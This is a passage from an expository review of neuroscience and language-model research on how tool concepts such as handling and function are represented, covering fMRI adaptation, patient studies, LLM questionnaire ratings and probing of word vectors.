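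The identical pairs are a more serious problem for the method, because they should have produced the most adaptation, yet activity rose in several regions. Geng and Schnur suggest that repetitions caught people's attention because they were rare, although one pair in six was a repetition. Thematic pairs also raised activity in part of the left temporo-parietal junction, although the abstract describes a reduction there. Geng and Schnur accept either a rise or a fall as a sign of adaptation, and repetition has raised activity in other experiments too. But accepting a change in either direction as support for a theory makes the theory much harder to disprove.

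Pictures have produced clearer results than words. Valério, Peres and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and behavioral similarity-driven tuning curves for manipulable objects*, showed 21 people between five and nine images of the same kind of object, such as different scissors from different angles, followed by images of something else. Repetition weakened the neural response, and the new object restored it to some degree. For scissors, the new object was a knife, a grater, a sponge or a match (from most to least similar). In a separate task, 42 other people pressed a button when the object changed, and took about 30 milliseconds longer for the most similar objects than for the least similar ones.

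In the scanner, the response recovered less after a change to a similar object than after a change to a dissimilar one in several visual areas, including parts of the fusiform gyrus on the underside of the brain and the lateral occipital complex, which processes complex shapes. However, the recovery did not rise steadily as the objects became less similar. In the group of areas with the clearest effect, the standardised responses from the most to the least similar objects were −0.15, 0.91, 0.15 and 0.91. Only the difference between the two extremes was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and part of that difference came from the analysis itself, because Valério and colleagues had selected voxels in which the response increased from the most to the least similar objects.

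Valério and colleagues calculated the similarity between objects as the cosine between lists of features that 130 people had produced for 80 objects. About 36% of the features concerned appearance and 20% function, but only 6% concerned actions. Large parts of the frontal and parietal lobes responded less when an object was repeated, but their response did not recover more for less similar objects. This would be expected if those regions represented how objects are handled, which the measure barely includes, but also if they did not represent similarity between objects at all.

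The scores for 54 hand postures and movements that Caglar and colleagues collected describe handling directly. Caglar and colleagues scanned 25 people who saw pictures and only had to decide whether each showed an animal or a tool. They then tested whether responses to 33 objects could be built up from responses to the separate movements. For object $o$, the predicted response of a voxel is

$$\hat{y}_o = \sum_{j=1}^{54} w_{oj}\, b_j$$

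where $w_{oj}$ is how strongly raters associated movement $j$ with the object, and $b_j$ is the voxel's estimated response to that movement. They estimated the $b_j$ from some of the objects and used them to predict the responses to others. The corkscrew's response would then include a contribution from wrist rotation that it shares with the screwdriver, much as a network's activation can be a sum of feature directions.

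The model of hand movements predicted activity in the left supramarginal gyrus, a parietal region important for using tools, and in some other areas. Caglar and colleagues compared its predictions with those from three image-recognition networks and from people's judgements of how the objects looked. All the models explained some of the activity in visual areas, but the model of hand movements predicted activity in the supramarginal gyrus significantly better than the others. The main finding was the same with new participants and with objects chosen so that similarity in handling depended less on similarity in looks.

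This is good evidence that the region represents more than shape. It is weaker evidence that the region represents how an object is handled separately from what it is for, because the purpose of each of the 33 objects largely determines how people move it. However, Almeida and colleagues found that their separate dimensions for looks, function and manipulation helped to explain brain responses when people only viewed objects.

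### Other reasons for a weaker response

Adaptation can have more than one explanation, even when the response falls as predicted. People often do a task faster the second time, and a quicker decision may need less neural activity. Maccotta and Buckner, in *Evidence for Neural Effects of Repetition that Directly Correlate with Behavioral Priming*, scanned 54 people while they classified words. In several regions, including the prefrontal cortex, people with larger reductions in activity also sped up more. So if "flashlight" makes a question about "lantern" easier to answer, some of the reduction may come from the easier decision rather than from shared neurons that represent lighting.

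*The relationship between fMRI adaptation and repetition priming* (2006) reports that the two effects are at least partly separate. In most of the object-selective regions that showed both, their reductions in activity added together, which suggests different mechanisms. This supports the view that adaptation is a real phenomenon, but any single result is less certain because both mechanisms may contribute to the same weak signal.

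Expectation can also reduce the response. Summerfield and colleagues (2008) found that the response to repeated faces fell more when repetitions were common, and so predictable, than when they were rare. Kaliukhovich and Vogels (2010) found no such effect when they recorded directly from the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, an area involved in recognising objects. Their result supports the usual neuronal explanation, but it may also mean that fMRI is especially sensitive to expectation.

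Expectation is hard to rule out with word pairs, because people often hear and read words like "flashlight" and "lantern" in similar settings. Geng and Schnur matched their taxonomic and thematic pairs for strength of association. But adaptation is measured by comparing related pairs with unrelated ones, and related words are generally easier to anticipate. The reduced response to related pairs could therefore have the same source as the clusters in a network trained only on which words occur together.

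A reduced response doesn't necessarily originate in the region where researchers measure it. A region that receives a weaker signal from elsewhere may respond less even if none of its own neurons have adapted. This matters for claims about the premotor cortex, because an overlap between two concepts in the temporal lobe could in principle reduce the premotor response.

### Losing purpose or handling

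Adaptation cannot show whether people need the shared neurons to understand the concepts, so evidence from patients like AA remains important. Buxbaum and Saffran (2002) followed up the earlier work on apraxia by asking patients to pick out objects that people handle alike, such as a typewriter and a piano, or objects with the same purpose, such as a broom and a vacuum cleaner.

According to Geng and Schnur's summary, patients with damage to frontal and parietal areas made more mistakes about how tools are handled, and fewer about what they are for, than patients with damage to the front of the lower temporal lobe. A difference in overall impairment or task difficulty alone would not produce this reversal. Knowing what a corkscrew is for and knowing how to move it therefore seem to depend at least partly on different brain tissue. The result also makes it difficult to argue that people can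 work out a tool's purpose only by re-enacting its use.

Studies of healthy people separate knowledge of function from knowledge of manipulation less clearly. *The Development of Object Function and Manipulation Knowledge* describes an experiment by Boronat and colleagues (2005) in which both kinds of judgement activated similar frontal and parietal regions, though manipulation activated them more strongly. But Canessa and colleagues (2008) found that frontal and parietal areas were more active for manipulation, while the front of the lower temporal lobe was more active for function. The results are compatible if people sometimes imagine using an object when asked about its purpose, even though they don't need to.

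*Inborn and experience-dependent models of categorical brain organization. A position paper* concludes from Boronat's experiment and a similar one by Kellenbach and colleagues that sensorimotor regions play a critical role in representing tools. But the stronger activity may accompany the judgements without being necessary for them. The patients are better evidence that these regions are critical, mainly for knowing how tools are handled.

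### Learning to use a new tool

Training experiments can keep an object's shape constant while changing what people know about it. Weisberg, van Turennout and Martin (2007) taught people to use unfamiliar objects as tools and scanned their brains before and after training. In the scanner, people only had to compare the objects by eye and were not told to think about their use. After training, the objects produced more activity in parietal, temporal and premotor areas. Shape alone can't explain the increase, because the objects had not changed.

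People who learn to use a tool normally learn what it is for and how to move it at the same time. They also spend time looking at it and paying attention to its parts. Increased activity in both temporal and motor areas after such training fits the idea that the brain represents purpose and handling in different places, but doesn't show which area represents which.

People can also learn how an object is handled by watching someone else. In *Observed Manipulation Enhances Left Fronto-Parietal Activations in the Processing of Unfamiliar Tools*, Rüther, Tettamanti and colleagues (2014) found increased activity in left frontal and parietal areas after people had watched others manipulate unfamiliar objects. Activity in areas associated with action therefore doesn't prove that the knowledge came from the person's own actions.

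Yee, Chrysikou and colleagues (2013) kept people's hands busy with a manual task and found that it interfered more with thinking about objects that people had more experience of handling. A scan could not have shown that occupying the motor system changes how well people perform. Barsalou would expect such interference if thinking about a pencil partly re-enacts holding one. Mahon and Caramazza could reply that a busy motor system sends disruptive signals to separate conceptual areas. The interference shows that the systems interact, although people still know what a pencil is while their hands are busy.

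### People born without hands

If concepts of hand tools had to come from hand movements, people born without hands should lack those concepts or have very different ones. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2016) tested people who were born with missing or severely shortened arms and had never been able to perform ordinary hand actions. These participants perceived and interpreted other people's hand actions about as well as people with typical limbs did. A person can therefore understand the twist of a wrist without having a motor program for it. However, recognising an action differs from knowing the concept of a tool, and people may do equally well on a test while solving it in different ways.

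In people with typical limbs, pictures of hands and pictures of tools activate overlapping parts of the visual cortex. Hands and tools don't look much alike, so grouping by appearance alone wouldn't explain the overlap. A common explanation is that hands and tools work together in actions. Striem-Amit, Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2017) looked for the overlap in five people born without hands and found it in four, so experience of using one's own hands isn't necessary for it to develop. They attribute it largely to inherited connections between brain areas.

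But the five participants used tools with their feet. Someone who turns a screwdriver with a foot learns that it has to rotate, feels the resistance of the screw and sees the result, even though the grip is quite different. All five had also seen other people's hands for as long as they could remember. The findings count against theories that knowledge of tools must come from experience with one's own hands, but leave open how much comes from other sensory and motor experience. A closer human comparison for a network trained only on text would be someone who had read about corkscrews but never seen, touched or used any tool, and no such person exists.

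## Comparing what models say with what people say

Some language models have learned about objects such as corkscrews only from text, while people have also seen or used them. Researchers can compare the two by giving models the same questionnaires that psychologists give to people. This doesn't require access to activations, so it works even on commercial models whose developers keep the internals secret.

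### Ratings of 4,442 words

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, collected ratings of 4,442 words from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini. The words all appear in two sets of human norms. The Lancaster norms supplied the sensory and motor ratings. The Glasgow norms, from 829 people, supplied ratings of seven properties that Xu and colleagues call non-sensorimotor: valence (how good or bad something is), arousal, dominance, size, association with a gender, concreteness, and how easy the thing is to imagine. The label describes only what raters were asked about, and Xu and colleagues don't claim that bodily experience plays no part in these properties.

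Xu and colleagues had each model rate the words four times, with nearly the same instructions as the human raters. When they asked a model how strongly it experienced a word through a sense or a movement, the reply was usually that it had no body. They therefore asked how strongly "human beings" experience the word, a question that text can help to answer.

They first compared the averaged ratings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the model and people rank the words in the same order. The correlation was above 0.5 for most non-sensorimotor properties and significantly lower for the senses and parts of the body. They then compared single runs of a model with single people. For 16 of the 28 pairings of a model with a non-sensorimotor property, they found no good evidence that the model's ratings matched a person's less closely than another person's did. The same was true of only 4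 of 24 pairings for the senses and 2 of 20 for parts of the body.

All six of those sensory and motor combinations involved GPT-4, and one was for the hand and arm. On that scale, GPT-4's ratings were closer to individual people's ratings than people's were to each other. Its averaged ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.66, slightly higher than its 0.64 for arousal. So GPT-4, the best of the four models, had no obvious deficit on the body part that matters most for using tools.

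Resembling people more than they resemble each other is easier than it sounds, though. Suppose that each person's ratings are the human average plus random noise, and that the ratings of two people correlate at $\rho$. If a model's ratings contain no noise and correlate with the human average at $r$, they correlate with a single person's at $r\sqrt{\rho}$. The model then does better than another person whenever

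$$r\sqrt{\rho} > \rho, \quad \text{that is,} \quad r > \sqrt{\rho}$$

If two people correlate at 0.36, a model needs only 0.6.

Xu and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis, which compares which items are similar in two systems. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, but "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" once taste and looks count too. For each domain, they used all the ratings to calculate the distance between every pair of words, then correlated each model's distances with each person's. For the OpenAI models, agreement was barely lower for the senses than for the non-sensorimotor properties (by 0.13 standard deviations) but much lower for parts of the body (by 1.87). For the Google models, it was much lower for both (by 2.46 and 2.24), with no significant difference between the senses and parts of the body. The reported decline from non-sensorimotor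 to sensory to motor therefore combines two different patterns.

Xu and colleagues suggest that motor ratings may be hard for models to match because people seldom describe movements in text, or because motor concepts depend more on having a body. The ratings don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Did images make the difference?

GPT-4 and Gemini learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text only. For each of the 18 properties, Xu and colleagues measured how much closer the model with visual training was to people than the text-only model was. The gain was larger for properties that correlate with vision in the human norms, such as being easy to imagine (0.69), than for those that don't, such as taste (0.01). The strength of a property's correlation with vision explained about 70% of the variation in gains for the OpenAI pair and 26% for the Google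 pair.

However, the models in each pair also differed in their text data, their later training and probably their size. The companies disclose little about any of this, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of the images. Better learning from text might also have produced the largest gains where the older model was worst.

In *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2025) looked for a closer match with human ratings by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-4o, a later model that also handles audio and video, on 3,611 words from the Lancaster norms. The table gives each model's correlation with the human ratings and the average correlation between the ratings of two random groups of ten people.

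| Sense | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Two groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 0.535 | 0.713 | 0.694 | 0.781 |
| Taste | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| Touch | −0.098 | 0.697 | 0.604 | 0.757 |
| Inside the body | 0.549 | 0.660 | 0.725 | 0.707 |
| Smell | 0.257 | 0.574 | 0.575 | 0.562 |
| Vision | 0.360 | 0.690 | 0.439 | 0.696 |

GPT-4o handles more kinds of sensory input, but its answers about vision matched people's much less closely. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sensory input either, because GPT-4o might be the smaller model. Lee and colleagues assume that the two models are similar in size, but OpenAI charged one-twelfth as much for input to GPT-4o.

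Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, collected ratings from 21 models, including two from Alibaba of the same nominal size, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3-VL 8B. Only the VL model takes images. For sensory properties, the text model's ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.30 for the VL model. For self-motion, the VL model had the higher correlation, 0.56 compared with 0.38. The two models probably differ in more than images, but these results make it hard to maintain that visual training reliably brings ratings closer to people's.

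The rows for taste and smell may be the most instructive. GPT-4 and GPT-4o agreed with people about as well as the two groups of people agreed with each other, although neither text nor pictures have a taste. (The comparison slightly favours the models, because Lee and colleagues compared them with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than the average of ten.)

The mistakes suggest how a model can do this. Both models rated "nostril" high for smell and "clothier" high for touch, but people did not. People smell with their nostrils, and a clothier handles fabrics. Lee and colleagues attribute such ratings to loose associations between words. But a general measure of how similarly people use two words explains little. It correlated at only 0.14 with both the differences between GPT-4's ratings and the differences between people's ratings.

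### Asked directly or left to choose

A rating question names the property, so it doesn't show whether the respondent would have mentioned it unprompted. Psychologists therefore also ask people to list whatever comes to mind about a concept. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh et al., 2023) used this task and others to test earlier language models on tools and reptiles. The concept similarities inferred from different tasks matched less well for the models than for people.

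Chlapanis and colleagues ran two listing experiments on their 21 models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. In one, the models listed four properties for each of 293 abstract nouns. The prompt included an example, "sympathy", with the answers hug, friends, joy and sun. Another model sorted the answers into sensorimotor properties, internal states and emotions, social situations, and verbal associations. For each noun, the researchers calculated the share of answers of each kind and correlated these shares with people's. The highest average correlation was 0.37, for Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers estimate that the correlation between two groups of people would be 0.97.

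The other experiment used 236 abstract words and different categories. The best model reached 0.33 according to the main text and 0.36 according to an appendix, compared with 0.91 for people. In both experiments, the models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled people's, and larger models were not reliably better. In the experiment with the 293 nouns, the models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and other internal states.

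Automatic sorting does not explain the gap. When Chlapanis and colleagues had people sort the answers of three models instead, the average correlation changed by only 0.014. The sorting model did agree with a human coder less often (on 67% of the properties) than two people had agreed with each other in the original experiment (77%). Translation may explain some of the gap for the 293 nouns, because the human norms for them come from German words. But the gap was about as wide in the other experiment, where the original instructions were in English.

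Chlapanis and colleagues consider the gap specific to abstract concepts because the models did better on 119 concrete words. But the models' best correlation on those words was 0.53, compared with at least 0.92 for people, so there is still a wide gap for concrete concepts, which include objects such as corkscrews.

The same models did much better when they rated 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reached an average correlation of 0.76. The human ceiling is given as 0.89 in the main text but about 0.78 in an appendix, so the remaining gap is either 0.13 or about 0.02. The sensory ratings of Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 all correlated with people's at 0.84 or more, higher than their ratings of emotional and social content. So, at least on this questionnaire, these three models don't show the drop in agreement with people from non-sensorimotor to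 sensory ratings that Xu and colleagues found in older models. Movement ratings were still weak, with correlations between 0.12 and 0.58, but they come from a single question about self-motion, which doesn't cover how a hand moves a tool.

The two tasks come apart partly because a list forces properties to compete. A model might rate "corkscrew" at 5 out of 5 for the hand and still list wine, bottle, cork and sommelier. (So might a person.) But a general preference for verbal associations would not be enough to produce such low correlations. Suppose that sensorimotor properties of a noun come to mind with strength $a$ and verbal associations with strength $b$, and that a model gives the verbal ones $w$ times as much weight as people do. The sensorimotor share of the model's list is then

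$$\frac{a}{a + wb} = \frac{1}{1 + w\,(b/a)}$$

A larger $w$ lowers the share for every noun but leaves the nouns in the same order, so the correlation with people would usually stay high. A correlation of 0.37 means the models also differ from people in which nouns evoke which kind of property.

People may choose what to list partly by remembering occasions when they felt sympathy or saw justice done. A language model produces words that are likely to follow the prompt, and later training on what makes a good answer adjusts which words it favors. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models can recover the relevant dimensions on request but don't use them in a human-like way when answering freely. In support, the researchers found features in two Gemma models that track the human ratings. Raising such features in one model shifted its lists in the expected direction.

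### Training a model on the ratings

Agreement with human ratings is also easy to teach. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, by training it further on 2,358 English words and their Lancaster ratings on all 11 scales. On 1,572 other words, the correlation between the model's table of distances and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

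Much of this carried over between languages. A version that learned from ratings of Dutch words reached 0.58 on the English ones, and the version trained on English improved from 0.13 to 0.64 on Dutch. There was also some transfer from the senses to movement. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet the correlation for parts of the body rose from 0.11 to 0.35. One possible reason is that people tend to use their hands on the things they know by touch. (For the hand alone, the Dutch version reached 0.68, but the paper gives the starting value as both 0.14 and 0.51.)

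Training on multiple-choice questions about perception improved the model's ratings much less. On 5 of the 11 scales, they were no better than the original model's.

Wu and colleagues describe the effect of training a model on ratings as a reorganisation of its representations. But they measured only the model's answers, so they cannot say what happened to its activations. The training used only words and numbers, so a large rise in agreement with human sensorimotor ratings doesn't require any new contact with objects.

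The starting scores also show that results depend on the questionnaire as well as the model. The same version of GPT-4o-mini had a correlation of −0.08 with people's ratings of vision in this experiment, and 0.33 in the one by Lee and colleagues. The two experiments used different words and different prompts. Lee and colleagues used the instructions written for people, while Wu and colleagues wrote a short prompt for each word and scale.

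### Drying one's feet with a shirt

Ratings and lists mostly cover familiar facts. Glenberg and Robertson (2000), in *Symbol Grounding and Meaning*, wanted situations that people were unlikely to have met before. They criticised theories that derive meaning from word statistics, such as latent semantic analysis (LSA). LSA counts how often each word occurs in each of about 30,000 encyclopedia articles and compresses the counts into a vector of some 300 numbers per word.

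In one of Glenberg and Robertson's scenarios, Erik has been wading barefoot in a lake and dries his feet with his towel, his shirt or his glasses, depending on the version. They chose the objects so that LSA rated the shirt and the glasses as equally unrelated to the rest of the story. People easily saw that using the shirt makes sense and using the glasses doesn't.

Glenberg and Robertson explained this with affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an object or place makes possible for a given agent. A chair affords sitting to a person but not to an elephant. In their account, people connect "shirt" to a real shirt or to a perceptual symbol in Barsalou's sense, work out what they could do with the shirt, and check whether this fits the rest of the sentence. They argued that LSA cannot do this even in principle, because its vectors have no connection to perception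 or action.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They had selected scenarios in which LSA could not tell the sensible object from the absurd one, so its failure was guaranteed, and a better method of learning from text might still succeed. Jones, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Distributional Semantics Still Can't Account for Affordances*, tested this with three neural language models on 18 of the original scenarios. Their main measure was surprisal,

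$$-\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to a word in its context. A word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3. BERT and RoBERTa, the two smaller models, showed no reliable difference between objects like the shirt and objects like the glasses. GPT-3, which was far larger and had learned from much more text, found the glasses-type objects significantly more surprising.

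Jones and colleagues then had 123 people rate how sensible the sentences were. Whether the object afforded the action explained 34% of the variation in these ratings, and GPT-3's surprisal explained 13%. Affordance still improved the predictions after accounting for surprisal, so they concluded that people use something beyond word statistics. But surprisal measures how expected a word is, and people were judging whether an action would work. GPT-3 might have done better if Jones and colleagues had asked it for that judgement.

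Glenberg and Jones returned to the topic in 2023 in The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world*, where they argue that people know what they can do with paper because they have hands that fold it. The same article, republished by The Decoder as *Why ChatGPT and other language AIs don't know what they're saying*, says that learning from earlier inputs, greater size and visual training may have influenced GPT-4's answers, but that new examples could still lead it to make mistakes. GPT-4 answered that a cup with the bottom cut off would hold water better than a light bulb with the bottom cut off, although the bulb, turned over, is a small glass bowl. One mistake by a model more than three years old is weak evidence about current models, and testers need fresh examples because later models may learn the published ones.

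Success on these tests would show that a model can work out whether an object would serve a new purpose. This ability is closer to knowledge of object function than of manipulation, because none of the questions depends on how the hand moves. For example, a shirt can replace a towel because both absorb water.

### Answers that come from text

A model can answer correctly that hammers involve the hand because many texts describe people holding and swinging them. Connell and Lynott (2024) point out in *What Can Language Models Tell Us About Human Cognition?* that patterns among words largely reflect the structure of the world. The more accurately text reflects how people handle things, the less a correct answer reveals about whether the model needed anything besides text.

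The human answers may also be in the training data. The Lancaster norms have been public since 2019, and Glenberg and Robertson published their work on Erik's shirt in 2000. GPT-4o-mini's low starting scores suggest that it was not just reproducing the Lancaster ratings, but we can't assume the same of models that score well. Researchers could rule out memorised norms by collecting new ratings after a model has finished training, but the model could still rely on memorised sentences about the objects being rated, such as hammers.

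Fresh ratings would not show which features produced the answers either. A model might rate "corkscrew" and "screwdriver" high for the hand because both words activate a feature for twisting, or it might reach the same ratings from separate facts about each tool, with no shared feature.

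## Finding properties along directions and subspaces

Researchers with access to a network's activations can look for a direction that separates things people twist from things people lever, rather than rely on the network's answers to questions about objects such as corkscrews. The same methods work on word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that simpler programs learn for each word from the words around it in text.

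### Three tools in six dimensions

Suppose a network has six directions at right angles to each other: two for settings, two for purposes and two for movements. Within each pair, an object scores 1 on the direction that applies to it and 0 on the other, which is called one-hot coding.

| | Kitchen | Workshop | Opens bottles | Drives screws | Twist | Lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corkscrew | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
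| Bottle opener | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Screwdriver | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Every vector has length $\sqrt{3}$, so the cosine between two objects is the number of 1s they share, divided by 3. The corkscrew's cosine is 2/3 with the bottle opener and 1/3 with the screwdriver. Projecting the vectors onto the movement subspace keeps only the last two columns, which are (1, 0) for the corkscrew and the screwdriver and (0, 1) for the bottle opener. The corkscrew's cosine with the bottle opener therefore falls to 0, and its cosine with the screwdriver rises to 1.

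Someone who compared only the full vectors would conclude that this network groups tools by purpose or setting, although it also records perfectly how people handle them. Suppose that a share $m$ of each object's squared length lies in the movement subspace. The overall cosine is then

$$\cos(\mathbf{x},\mathbf{y}) = m\,c_M + (1-m)\,c_R$$

where $c_M$ is the cosine within that subspace and $c_R$ the cosine within everything else. Here $m$ is 1/3. If it were 0.02, identical handling would add only 0.02 to the overall cosine. Representational similarity analysis can miss a manipulation subspace for this reason, because it usually starts from overall similarities.

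The columns of a real network have no labels, so researchers first have to find the subspace.

### Scales between opposites

One way to find a direction is to name its two ends. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, built a scale for size by subtracting the vectors for "small", "little" and "tiny" from those for "large", "big" and "huge". This gives nine differences, and their average is the scale $\mathbf{s}$. The position of a word with vector $\mathbf{x}$ on the scale is

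$$\text{score}(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{s}}{\|\mathbf{s}\|}$$

In the toy example, a scale from "lever" to "twist" gives the corkscrew and the screwdriver about 0.71 and the bottle opener −0.71.

Grand and colleagues used GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from how often words occur near each other in about 42 billion words of web text. They tested 52 pairs of a category and a property, such as animals by size or clothing by cost, and had 25 people rate the items in each. The median correlation between the projections and the average human ratings was 0.47. It was highest for first names by gender (0.94) and lowest for cities by cost (−0.15). The match was significant on both of their measures for 32 of the 52 pairs.

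The method needed words from both ends of the scale. Projecting the words onto only "large", "big" and "huge", or only the opposite end, lowered the median correlation to 0.06. The results didn't depend entirely on extreme cases like whales and mice. In the 32 successful combinations, removing the ten most extreme items lowered the median correlation from 0.61 to 0.47, but people also agreed with each other slightly less about the remaining items.

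The direction of a property's line depends considerably on the words chosen for its two ends. In the 2018 preprint *Semantic projection*, the average cosine between one of a property's nine lines and the mean of the other eight was only 0.533. Lines for the same property were still more similar than lines for different properties, which had an average cosine of 0.095.

None of the 17 properties concerned what an object is for or how the hand moves, and the nine categories did not include tools. Twisting would also be harder to test than size because it has no natural opposite. A scale could run from "twist", "turn" and "rotate" to "lever", "pry" and "lift", but "twist" can also refer to a plot twist or a dance.

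*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) later applied the method to the vectors that a language model assigns to words before any further processing. The words' positions on scales such as kind–cruel correlated highly with human ratings, but the many scales reduced to a subspace of about three dimensions. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) found a similar pattern in the activations of later layers, using 360 words and 32 scales, including soft–hard. The cosine between two scales also predicted how strongly people's ratings on them correlated.

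Any single scale needs careful interpretation because it may partly measure another property. If soft–hard points partly in the same direction as beautiful–ugly, a word can score as soft because it is beautiful. Similarly, a scale for twisting could match human ratings because it partly measures whether something is mechanical or made of metal.

### Directions learned from ratings

Regression doesn't require anyone to name opposites. It starts with human ratings and finds the direction that predicts them best. For words with vectors $\mathbf{x}_i$ and ratings $r_i$, ridge regression chooses the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$ that minimise

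$$\sum_i (r_i - \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}_i - b)^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{w}\|^2$$

The second term penalises large weights, and $\alpha$ sets how heavily. Researchers call such a predictor a probe and test it on words outside its training data.

A probe may find something that merely accompanies the property. Suppose one trains a probe for "opens bottles" on the three tools, with ratings of 1, 1 and 0 and a very small penalty. Every bottle opener in this training set is in the kitchen, so the penalty makes the probe divide the weight equally between purpose and setting:

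$$\text{score} = 0.5 + 0.25\,(\text{kitchen} - \text{workshop}) + 0.25\,(\text{opens bottles} - \text{drives screws})$$

This gives the right answer for all three. But a whisk, whose only similarity to them is being in the kitchen, scores 0.75, while a bottle opener on the workshop wall scores 0.5.

Gupta and colleagues, whose network predicted the Lancaster ratings from word vectors, randomly assigned 70% of 34,110 words and phrases to training, 15% to tuning and 15% to the final test. They also tried a simpler method, which averages the ratings of the five training words with the most similar vectors. With vectors from word2vec, another program that learns from neighbouring words, the simpler method had a slightly lower average error than the network (0.015 compared with 0.016). It uses only overall similarity, so in that case good predictions didn't require a direction for touch or the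 hand. With vectors from the language model BERT, the network did better (0.016 compared with 0.020), so it probably extracted information beyond overall similarity.

The network also has a hidden layer, which makes its success harder to interpret. *Grounding Probes* (2026) explains that a probe with several layers may compute the property itself, while a linear probe can recover only what the activations already encode linearly. A linear probe's success is therefore better evidence that a direction for the property exists.

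In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026) collected ratings on the same 11 scales from native Mandarin speakers. In their third study, they used ridge regression to predict the ratings of 2,859 words from word vectors. The predicted ratings had an average rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. The distances between all pairs of words in the predicted ratings correlated at 0.54 with those in the human ratings.

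The two studies' results seem to conflict on which senses are hardest to predict. In the English study, errors were lowest for taste and smell and highest for vision and hearing. In the Chinese study, vision had the highest correlation (0.78), taste had the lowest (0.39), and smell was also among the lowest.

Much of the disagreement comes from the measures. Ratings of taste and smell vary little, which keeps the errors small. A rank correlation, on the other hand, depends on the order of all the words, including whether "hyphen" tastes slightly more than "Tuesday". More than 80% of the Chinese words had ratings below 1 out of 5 for taste and for smell. If a fraction $p$ of words have a taste, and a probe identifies exactly those words but orders the words within each group at random, its expected rank correlation in a large sample is

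$$\rho = 3p(1-p)$$

which is 0.48 when $p$ is 0.2. A probe could thus distinguish food from everything else perfectly and still look mediocre. Chen and colleagues partly blame a weak signal in the word vectors. But their predictions for taste and smell also explained a comparatively high share of the variance in the ratings, which suggests that the skewed ratings matter more.

There is less evidence for the body. Gupta and colleagues report that their network did better than guessing the average on all 11 scales, but they break down the errors only for the senses. In the Chinese study, the correlations for all five body parts lie between those for taste and vision. The clearest ranking of body parts comes from a test in which Gupta and colleagues asked 281 students which made-up words, such as "sweadles", best fitted a sense or a part of the body. The students' choices correlated with the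 network's predictions for the torso (0.57) and the hand and arm (0.43), but not significantly for the foot and leg, the head, the mouth, touch or smell. Because the made-up words don't refer to real objects, this test measures associations with spelling and sound more than knowledge of objects.

### Human-like structure from text alone

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make a much stronger claim than the probing studies do. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, they argue that a model can acquire important parts of human conceptual structure just by learning to predict text. Most of their tests used LLaMA3-70B, a Meta model trained only to predict text. They gave it descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite", each followed by an arrow and the matching word, and then a new description followed only by an arrow. They used the activation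 at that last arrow as the model's representation of the concept.

They first used these activations to predict which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out. The model's similarities predicted the choice correctly in 52.4% of cases, compared with 43.5% for ordinary word vectors. Guessing gives 33.3%, and disagreement between people limits accuracy to 67.7%, so the model got a little over halfway from chance to that limit.

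They then repeated the test with the 52 combinations from Grand and colleagues. The median rank correlation was 0.817, and 48 combinations had correlations above 0.5. This time, though, they gave the model examples of the two extremes, such as an ant and a whale for size, then had it rate each item and took the activation from that point. The activation may therefore contain a rating the model has just computed. This is still evidence that the model can find the answer, but weaker evidence that it represents a whale's size whenever it processes the word "whale".

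The claim conflicts with the conclusion of Xu, Peng and colleagues that models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor properties but not sensorimotor ones. Some of the conflict comes from differences in which properties were tested. The rating study counted four of the 17 properties (size, valence, arousal and gender) as non-sensorimotor, and its models handled them comparatively well. The 17 do not include hand movements or object function, so a high median does not show how well models recover the motor ratings, on which the older models did worst.

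The two studies' results still conflict on sensory properties such as temperature, loudness and wetness, but the studies measured different things. One measured properties of the object itself, such as how wet dolphins are, which people may well write down. The other measured how strongly a person experiences the object through a sense such as touch, which a text may never mention even if it describes the object correctly.

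The studies do agree that some properties are missing from the activations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared the activations with 66 dimensions derived from millions of human similarity judgements and found the largest gaps in colour, followed by texture and shape. This is compatible with the older finding by Abdou and colleagues that models arrange colour words much as people see colours, because a model can represent orange as lying between red and yellow without representing the colour of a particular object.

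### Angles between subspaces

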